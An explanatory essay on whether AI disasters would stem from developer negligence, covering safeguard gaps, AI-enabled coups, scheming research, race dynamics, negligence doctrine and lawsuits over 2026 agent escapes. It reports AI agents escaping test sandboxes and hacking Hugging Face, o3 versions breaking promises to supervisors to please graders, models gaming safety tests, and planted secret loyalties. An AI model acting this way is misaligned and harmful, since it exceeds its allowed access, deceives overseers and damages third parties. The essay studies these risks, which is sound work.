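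It is harder to say how often the crime depends on *weak* safeguards, though sometimes the lapse is plain. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. If a criminal got help through such a gap, it would be because of an oversight.

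Other criminals would succeed even if developers were careful. In December 2025 AISI reported that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested. Greater care did make this harder. For one kind of biological misuse, the effort required rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between models released six months apart.

A criminal can also avoid the most careful companies by downloading a model whose weights are public and removing any safeguards. In 2025 these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI describes a narrower gap since then. It cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, a careful frontier developer gives the rest of the world several months to repair its software. The crime would still depend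 on some developer having released the model, but that developer would be careless only if releasing such a model is careless in itself.

### Seizing power from inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a malicious actor who may not need to get past any safeguards. People who seize power have always depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. A leader who can replace them with AI systems no longer needs their consent. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about systems with *secret loyalties*. Somebody builds these loyalties in during training, and they stay hidden while an army or a government adopts the systems. The paper also warns that a few people at a company or in a government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

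Ordinary precautions would stop some of these plans. A company can train its models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and require several people to approve a change to training. Davidson and colleagues recommend such measures. If a company skipped them and a rogue engineer planted a loyalty, the plot would have needed the company's carelessness as much as the engineer's malice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, one of which is that the risk from *deliberately engineered* misalignment, such as a planted loyalty, is low.

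A chief executive who plans a coup will not install checks against himself. Blaming a negligent board, or a government that failed to supervise the company, explains little, because almost every successful crime can be blamed on somebody's negligence in the same way. For plots led from the top, malice is the better explanation and divided control is the remedy. Nobody has good evidence on how likely such plots are, because the argument rests on what AI could do and on past coups by people.

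### Models that hide their aims

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the most thorough case for worrying about scheming. A model would scheme if it understood it was in training, cared about something beyond the current task, and concluded that scoring well now would help it gain power later. Carlsmith's main argument is that a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, since good behavior protects any of them from correction, and that far fewer goals match what the developer wanted. If training selects a model for scoring well, regardless of its reasons, it may well select a schemer. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a model that is capable of it and that a developer trains with ordinary methods to pursue goals.

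Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general. Far more possible networks memorize their training examples than find the underlying pattern, yet training reliably produces ones that find it. Counting possible goals therefore proves little unless experiments show which goals training favors.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models try to do what their developers want or to score well with the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. These motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards being helpful.

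The researchers separated them by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior had to come from their beliefs about who wanted what.

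The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. Converting the percentages to odds shows how much the belief mattered:

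Late version: (0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68

Early version: (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2

The model's belief that the grader wanted the task finished doubled its odds of breaking a promise early in training and multiplied them by 68 later on.

Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, though it was stronger on some tasks than others. They also tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it identified the right group each time. When they changed the beliefs of another version, trained to cheat on tests, its behavior moved toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

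The study did not show that any of these models was a schemer. Its method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues a high grade for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, and the o3 versions were not the product that customers used. Reward-seeking still complicates the negligence account, because a model that pursues high grades will do well on a safety test if it can guess what the test rewards. A developer could run every customary test, get good results and release a dangerous model without having been careless by the standards of the time. Now that the study is public, a developer that relies on such tests alone has less excuse.

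### Low risk because of low ability

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic tried to show that its models would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons included that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behavior without the company knowing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

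Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this reasoning for METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face breach. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

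This was a fairly light review. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But their judgment is consistent with METR's other reviews. A year earlier, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited abilities. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models doing AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

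If a company is safe only because its models are weak, it becomes less safe as they improve, even if it stays just as careful. If METR is right, scheming is probably not the main danger today, since even a model that wanted to cause a catastrophe would probably fail. That supports the negligence account, but only until models are capable enough to succeed. Nobody can say when that will be, because METR doubts the tests meant to detect it.

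### Reasonable companies in an unreasonable race

Competition could produce a disaster even if every company behaved as well as its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow a team down. Each team chooses the level of precaution that is best for itself given what the others are doing, so in a sense no team makes a mistake. The danger can still be high, and it can rise with the number of teams and their hostility toward one another. It also rises as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions.

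Suppose that five companies each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, and that each could halve its own risk by delaying its next model. If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one company delays, the total risk falls only to 8.7%, and that company may lose its customers. If all five delay, the total risk falls to 4.9% and none of them falls behind the others. Each can correctly say that delaying alone would achieve little, but each still imposes a 2% risk of catastrophe on everybody else.

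Legally, following the industry's habits is a weak defense when the habits themselves are careless. One can therefore describe the whole race as negligence by five companies at once, though that doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. Krueger's warning about asking careless developers to be more careful applies here, since they would still have an incentive to hurry, which a rule binding all five companies would remove.

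Competition has not made restraint impossible. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the 2026 incidents, and that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now want AI development as a whole to slow down. If a company can slow down at least a little on its own, it cannot blame its rivals for every risk it takes.

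Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies can therefore disagree in good faith about how much caution is enough, and competition pushes them to believe that less will do. Common standards would make it much easier to distinguish a careless company from one whose rivals pushed it into taking risks.

### Whether any amount of care is enough

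Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of a careful frontier developer. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow a modern AI by rewarding behavior, rather than designing its aims, and end up with whatever drives happened to produce that behavior. Evolution similarly "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. A superhuman AI with slightly wrong drives, they argue, would have no reason to keep humanity alive and could defeat it.

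Yudkowsky and Soares expect even careful engineers to fail at making superhuman AI safe, because its first serious failure would kill everyone. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but here they could learn only from the failures of weaker systems, which might behave quite differently. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only careful course is not to build superhuman AI, and they want an international ban.

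*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to the year's escapes by AI agents. Those agents did have aims that nobody chose for them. But their developers found out, survived and changed their methods, as one would hope if people can learn to control AI step by step. The main disagreement is over how far that learning will carry over to much more capable models.

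The philosopher William MacAskill criticized the book on this point in 2025. He pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system, test it in invented situations and train it again. He also thought the book's argument relied too heavily on a sudden leap in ability, since gradual progress would leave time for AI to help make its successors safe. The studies of reward-seeking weaken his first objection, because a model that recognizes a test may hide what the developer is testing for. They do not show that every such model would kill everyone. The evidence for that much stronger claim is still mostly argument by analogy.

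If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superhuman AI with present methods is grossly negligent, or reckless if the builder has understood the argument. The negligence account would then be true, but better sandboxes, audits and incident reports would hardly help. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He argues that if the world mainly needs "operational excellence" and companies that care about safety, Anthropic has to improve some of its operations but could probably do so, whereas if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim whoever is in charge.

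### Where more care helps

The rival accounts matter most for deciding what to do, and the right response depends on both the developer and the model. The 2026 escapes belong mainly in the careless, misaligned cell of the table below. The cells are not fully independent, because careless training can produce a misaligned model. Nobody knows how the total risk divides among them, so the strong thesis is a bet that most of it lies in the right-hand column.

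| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-behaved model** | The remaining dangers are determined criminals, plots by insiders, rivals' models and blameless accidents. Stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids help, as do divided control inside companies and rules that bind every developer. | Ordinary precautions help most: secure weights, filters against misuse, limited permissions, thorough testing before release and outside audits. |
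| **Misaligned model** | More of the same care helps less. Research on alignment, tests that a model cannot game, monitoring that doesn't rely on the model's honesty, and joint limits on new abilities help more. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, only not building is enough. | Sound sandboxes, live monitoring and clear rules for stopping a run can prevent harm now. Better checks on what training rewards can make the next model less likely to misbehave. |

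## How does a court decide whether an AI developer took reasonable care?

To win compensation from an AI developer for negligence in a US court, an injured person has to prove five things. The developer must have owed the person a *duty* of care and *breached* it by failing to take reasonable care. The breach must be both the *factual cause* and the *proximate cause* of the injury, and the injury must be a kind of *damage* that the law compensates. The person must show that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. Judges in each state develop their own law of negligence, so the details vary.

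### From duty to damage

In the earlier example, a company never examined its network's gateway, so its model escaped and sixty hospital patients died. The patients' families would probably have little trouble showing that the company owed the patients a duty of care. US courts generally require reasonable care of anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and the company owes it even to people who have never heard of the company. Choi thinks some courts might still find no duty where a free public service harms somebody remote. A judge decides whether there is a duty, often early in the case, and a ruling that there is none can bar a whole category of claims.

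The breach here is the missing inspection. To prove factual cause, the families must show that the patients would have lived *but for* the breach, not just that the model killed them. This means showing that an inspection would have found the flaw and that the company would then have fixed it or called off the test. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, expects this requirement to defeat many claims against AI developers, because models are too opaque for anyone to show what more testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that judges often accept thin evidence of causation once the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to turn back for a crewman whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court still required full damages.

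Proximate cause excludes injuries that are too remote, or too different from the danger that made the conduct careless. The developer need not have been able to foresee the exact chain of events. A company testing a model's ability to break into computers can foresee that the model might escape and disable important systems, even if nobody there thought of hospitals. If a patient's brother crashed his car while rushing to the hospital, a court might well find his injuries too remote.

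Damage usually means bodily injury or harm to property. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can issue a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim. Likewise, nobody has a negligence claim over a careless AI test that nearly causes a catastrophe but does no damage.

Companies are usually liable for their employees' carelessness, but less often for that of independent contractors, and Choi suspects that AI companies may outsource work for this reason. But a company that outsources work can still be sued for its own carelessness. When the contractor Irregular left internet access on during Anthropic's tests, Anthropic could have checked the connection itself, and an injured third party could sue Anthropic for not doing so.

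English law has the same elements but differs in several ways. A judge decides nearly every case without a jury. Courts extend the duty of care to new situations step by step, by analogy with earlier cases, and are slow to make one person pay for another's crime. One exception, *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), resembles an AI escape. Officers guarding young offenders on an island went to bed, and several of the offenders got away and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. Breaking a safety statute is sometimes a separate wrong, but it does not automatically prove negligence.

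### The Hand formula

Most negligence trials depend on whether there was a breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and jurors get little guidance on how to decide this. Under California's standard instruction, they must decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The best-known attempt at a more exact test came from a case about a barge accident.

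In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when several broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her bottom, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her bargee, the man in charge of her, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have pumped her out. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for his absence. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

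B < P × L

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

The comparison makes sense only at the margin, where P is the amount by which one particular precaution would have reduced the probability. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million checking a sandbox, and a breakout would cost outsiders $500 million. If the check cuts the chance of a breakout from 1% to 0.2%, the expected saving is

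(0.01 − 0.002) × $500 million = $4 million

and omitting the check is negligent. If it cuts the chance only to 0.8%, the saving is

(0.01 − 0.008) × $500 million = $1 million

and the company may skip it, even if the model later breaks out. A lawyer who multiplied the whole 1% by the loss would get $5 million and wrongly conclude that the company should have paid for the check in both cases.

The same method shows how much precaution a developer must take. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns of the table below compare each program with the next cheaper option.

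| Program | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra harm avoided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step is worth its cost, so a company that stopped at the advanced program would be negligent. But suppose a fourth program would cost another $300 million and halve the remaining risk. It would prevent only $100 million of harm on average, so the company could reasonably decline it. If the disaster then happened, the victims would have no negligence claim over the missing program. Hawthorne raises this problem for AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* and asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

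Juries seldom do this calculation, and many people dislike putting a price on lives. The formula mostly helps organize an argument. Judge Barbier reasoned much this way about repeating the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. English judges have sometimes given less weight to the burden of precautions. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. The club won because balls so rarely went that far, but Lord Reid thought that where the risk was substantial, the difficulty of preventing it should not count, and that people should not play cricket on a ground where they could not do so safely.

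### When nobody knows the probability

The sandbox example included a probability, but a developer training a new kind of model has no record of past disasters from which to calculate one. The worst loss some researchers fear is human extinction. Richard Posner, a federal judge who did much to popularize the Hand formula, explored how such problems affect the calculation in *Catastrophe* (2004).

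One of Posner's examples was a particle accelerator. Physicists had considered a remote possibility that its collisions would create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, which he thought conservative, and tried a probability of one in 10 million a year. That gave an expected loss of $60 million a year, which one could compare with the value of the research. But the probability was a guess. At one in 10 billion, the expected loss is $60,000 a year, which hardly matters. At one in 100,000, it is $6 billion a year, which would probably justify shutting the accelerator down. Experts could disagree by that much without any of them making an obvious mistake.

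The loss is just as uncertain. If it includes everyone who might have lived in the future, it becomes so large that almost any precaution is justified, including never building the model. But a developer could use the same reasoning to defend building the model, by saying that it might prevent extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic. With enormous losses on both sides, the result depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

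Posner suggested working backward. A company that skips a $2 million check is acting as though the check would reduce the risk of extinction by less than

$2 million ÷ $600 trillion ≈ 1 in 300 million

A court could then ask what grounds the company had for such confidence. This is a better question than what the true probability was, because engineers can testify about their grounds. But this test may require too much, since a company could think of thousands of $2 million checks with some remote connection to extinction and could not run them all. Posner also proposed looking for precautions whose benefits clearly exceed their costs on any plausible estimate, without trying to find the ideal amount of spending.

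No court will ever hear a case about human extinction, but a smaller disaster will usually be enough to show that the precaution was worthwhile. The families of the hospital patients could show that the harm to hospitals alone justified inspecting the gateway, and would gain little by arguing about extinction.

### What other companies do

Lawyers often can't do the arithmetic, so they look for other evidence of what care was reasonable, most obviously what comparable companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following those standards is a weaker defense, largely because of another decision by Hand in a case about boats.

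In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a receiver cost little and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting one. He formally ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, but the case became the leading authority on how industry custom bears on negligence.

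In frontier AI, a "custom" may be the habit of five competing companies. If they all gave hacking agents some route to the internet during tests, that alone would not make the practice reasonable.

Choi considers a different rule, borrowed from medicine. Doctors and lawyers usually owe *customary care*, so a court judges them by what their profession does. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a respectable minority is enough. Choi thinks this may suit AI better because methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are safest. Courts would still allow claims over obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would testify about the customs. But AI companies are developing their customs during a race, without the long time doctors had. The customary standard would also give up the main benefit of *The T.J. Hooper*, which lets a court find a whole industry's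 customs careless, just when the whole AI industry might be lagging.

Under either rule, expertise raises the standard. Choi suggests that a court might expect someone who builds AI models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but hold a worker who cleans training data to the standard of a high school or college graduate. Neither would have to adopt research so new that practitioners had not yet established its value. A company that knows more than its rivals must use what it knows. If it learns from its own experiments that agents can escape a popular kind of sandbox, it cannot defend itself by saying that everyone else still uses that sandbox. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives companies a reason not to run such experiments.

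### Promises and statutes

A developer's published policies are evidence too. Suppose a developer announces that it will stop any run in which an agent attacks the developer's network, and then lets one continue. The policy shows that the developer foresaw the danger and considered the precaution practical. US courts generally treat such a lapse as evidence of negligence but not automatic proof, because automatic proof would leave a developer that promised more than the law required worse off than one that promised nothing.

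In many states, breaking a statute proves breach by itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. This rule is called *negligence per se*. Obeying a statute is usually not a complete defense. Negligence per se will help victims less where an AI law mainly requires disclosure. If a company illegally failed to report an earlier escape, for example, the families would still have to show that the report would have saved the patients.

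Voluntary standards fall between customs and statutes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that these standards already have legal force and that many frontier developers fail to meet them. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance that suggested planning how to halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. The paper treats such a plan as part of the accepted standard, and cites evidence from the same year that many developers did not appear to have one. It concludes, by analogy with *The T.J. Hooper*, that many companies are already breaching at least one duty of care, unless they have unpublished plans.

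This overstates the law. The guidance is one suggestion in a voluntary document, and NIST lets companies apply its framework as they see fit. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes an earlier criticism that much in the framework "remains underdetermined", which makes it hard for a court to say what would violate it. Nobody has a claim over a missing plan until its absence causes an injury. Evidence from 2024 is also a poor guide to what a company has in its files now.

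The practical case for a halt plan is stronger than the legal one. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently had no clear stopping rule when they let the test run continue in June 2026. A halt plan is an inexpensive precaution, like the radios missing from the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a jury could easily understand why a company testing hacking agents needed one.

### Behavior that nobody predicted

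A developer might argue that no one could have predicted or prevented what its model did. Weil thinks negligence law cannot counter this argument. Courts ask whether a defendant carried out an activity carefully, and seldom whether the activity was worth doing. For example, few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer route because it was prettier. By the same reasoning, a company that took every known precaution with an unpredictable model would not be negligent for releasing it.

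Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model despite the danger can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. No warning or extra test could cure that breach. Choi thinks a developer would be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if it could not foresee the specific harm. California no longer lets defendants escape civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. In the pending lawsuits that Ramakrishnan examined, developers claimed to have taken reasonable precautions and had not argued that dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

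These authorities support the argument that building a model nobody can contain is itself careless. But the risk must be unreasonable given the benefits, and judges may refuse to let a jury decide whether an industry should exist. The argument will probably work better against the release of one model with alarming test results than against the training of frontier models in general.

### Crimes by users and thieves

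Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold sellers liable for their customers' crimes. A car dealer need not check whether a buyer has a license, and many courts have protected gun makers from liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern tendency is to treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies publish warnings about misuse of their models, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. However, courts can interpret "foreseeable" broadly or narrowly, so different states may reach different results on the same facts.

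A developer can take reasonable care and still foresee that someone will use its model to commit a crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer should not be liable merely because it sold a model that teaches well. The case would be different if it had released a model that could plan an attack on a power grid and had not installed an affordable filter against such requests. The victims would still have to show that the filter would have stopped the attack. If the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it privately, the victims might never find out which model was used.

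The law is firmer when someone steals something dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognized that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan applies the same principle to model weights. A developer that let an employee copy a model with lethal capabilities could be liable for what the thief did with it.

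### Losses of money alone

Negligence law protects people much better against physical injury and property damage than against financial loss. If a carelessly trained AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has suffered *pure economic loss*, which US courts usually do not compensate unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. One reason is that a single careless statement can cost any number of people money. Choi notes exceptions, including professional malpractice and some data theft cases.

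Ramakrishnan illustrates the gap with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes what sound like shrewd market predictions. A passerby who invests on the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue the trader for failing to contain it. Existing doctrine barely distinguishes this case from one in which an AI agent commits fraud, though the two seem entirely different. Similar gaps exist for severe emotional distress and for a security system that locks an innocent shopper in a store.

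This gap in tort law might even cover the breach of Hugging Face, which caused little physical damage that we know of. Much of the cost presumably came from investigating and repairing the breach. Ramakrishnan thinks current tort law would offer no remedy in a very similar hypothetical case, where a model repeatedly enters a company's database and the company spends heavily to protect itself.

His solution is a new duty, narrower than a general duty to prevent financial loss. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit acts, such as fraud, that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. For a computer break-in that causes only financial loss, courts would draw on the federal anti-hacking law. The agent would not become a legal person, and only a careless developer would be liable.

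Ramakrishnan cites as precedent a 2023 New York case in which the state's highest court allowed a suit against an investment bank that had failed to supervise an employee who committed fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the bank had reason to know that the employee was a special risk. Frontier developers have seen deceptive behavior in tests of their models, and they made the models, whereas the bank had only hired the employee. Many developers have also promised governments to guard against such behavior. The promises are a weaker argument, as Ramakrishnan partly concedes, because few victims will have relied on them.

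### When the evidence is inside the company

The families of the hospital patients would need the company's test results, its internal messages and an expert to explain them. US courts can order a defendant to hand over documents before trial, but this is slow and expensive, and the cost may push a family to settle for a small sum. Independent experts can also be hard to find, because many specialists outside the frontier companies used to work at them and may still own shares, and outside testing groups depend on those companies for access to their models.

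Mukherjee and Chang warn in *Operational Agency* (2026) that when one agent creates others to do parts of its task, the link between a human decision and the eventual harm may become too obscure to trace. They suggest examining the system for signs of human fault, for example by treating its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can often avoid looking inside the AI model. In lawsuits about dangerous cars, courts consider the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car and that car model's record of fatal accidents, and they could consider similar evidence about AI.

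Ramakrishnan also proposes a *behavioral malfunction doctrine* to make a victim's case easier to start. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man. He did not have to prove how it fell, since barrels rarely fall from warehouses unless somebody was careless. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, if a model encouraged a user to commit suicide, the user's family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the family but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

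Courts would need to define a malfunction. They might define it as conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, conduct that violates the public's clear expectations of safety, or conduct that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. The hospital escape would qualify under any of these definitions.

A jury allowed to infer carelessness from a disastrous AI malfunction could do so even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. How often the jury would be right depends on how much more often careless developers' models cause such disasters. If they caused three for every one caused by careful developers' models, the jury would be right three times in four. If the numbers were equal, it would be right half the time. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Anthropic's failure to find a single root cause for one model's misconduct suggests that careful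 developers will have malfunctions too. Hindsight bias would also make jurors more likely to infer carelessness.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. The weaker version seems safer for now because it lets a family bring its case to court without requiring a careful company to prove it was not negligent.

### The case for relying on negligence

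Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law mainly because it covers more situations. Many scholars would rather treat AI models as products, and the first US court to consider the question for a chatbot did so. But product liability applies to things that a company sells or distributes, and some of the worst dangers could arise before any sale. A spy might steal a model's weights from a server or intercept them on the way to a government laboratory. A developer might lend a dangerous model to an outside tester without noticing that a criminal works there. An agent might escape from an internal test, as OpenAI's did. Negligence law covers all of these cases because a developer that creates a risk owes a duty of care even if it hasn't sold anything.

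Negligence also focuses the jury on the right questions. In a typical California product case, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. But a model's weights emerge from training, and nobody designs them the way an engineer designs a brake. The issue may instead be whether the company tested for long enough, or had enough staff to review its automatic alarms. In a negligence case, a jury can consider these questions about the company's conduct together.

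Another advantage of negligence is that it lets courts weigh an AI system's benefits. A medical chatbot may contribute to a death by giving a plausible but wrong diagnosis, yet it may also save many other people. A developer that had to pay for every such error might withdraw the service or make it too cautious to be useful. Under negligence, the developer pays only if offering the service in that form was unreasonable.

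In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one approach to liability can cover AI's many uses. They would apply negligence to some AI harms, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Ramakrishnan is open to some product liability as a supplement, and thinks that no form of liability can replace government regulation.

Choi and Ramakrishnan both prefer negligence, but Choi's proposal would give more power to experts and Ramakrishnan's would give more to juries. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot by a method that a respectable minority of experts recommends, and the chatbot then persuades a delusional user to attack a neighbor. Under Choi's customary standard, the developer would have a good defense if those experts testified that its testing was sound. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the jury could find against the developer based on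 the chatbot's behavior alone. Choi's rule would work better if AI experts had tested their customs against long experience, as surgeons have. While those customs are still new and the companies that set them are racing each other, juries have good reason to look beyond them.

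## Do the lawsuits against AI developers allege carelessness or something worse?

In September 2026 a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. It accused the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which applies only to those who act knowingly, and did not claim negligence. California's attorney general sued seven weeks later and also claimed that OpenAI had known of the danger. Negligence claims are more common in lawsuits over chatbots, a few of which have led to rulings on the duties AI developers owe the public.

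### What OpenAI's staff and agents knew

The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so LASST has to show knowledge in some other way. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that LASST claims both that the agents themselves acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

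The claim about the agents is more unusual. METR found agents that recognized they were overstepping, and courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their employer. But a model is neither an employee nor a legal person. A court would have to accept something like Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat some AI conduct as intentional before it could attribute the model's knowledge to OpenAI.

The claim about the staff is more conventional, but "willful blindness" is a more serious charge than it may sound. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A willfully blind person believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, which the Court distinguished from both recklessness and negligence. A California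 judge need not use a definition from a patent case. Under that definition, however, LASST would have to show that somebody at OpenAI thought the agents were very probably breaking into outsiders' computers and chose not to check.

The published facts don't show willful blindness. The on-call staff who let the June run continue knew about an attack inside OpenAI's own network, and the leaders who restarted testing in July had not worked out what that attack meant. Those lapses may be negligent or even reckless. LASST's best evidence for willful blindness is that one team had already seen some agents using the internet without permission in May. LASST might learn more from internal messages if the case gets far enough for it to obtain them.

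Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but called the suit "completely without merit".

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. He claims that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his central allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Foreseeability is a term used in negligence law, while knowledge of the danger suggests recklessness. Bonta does not have to choose between the two at this stage.

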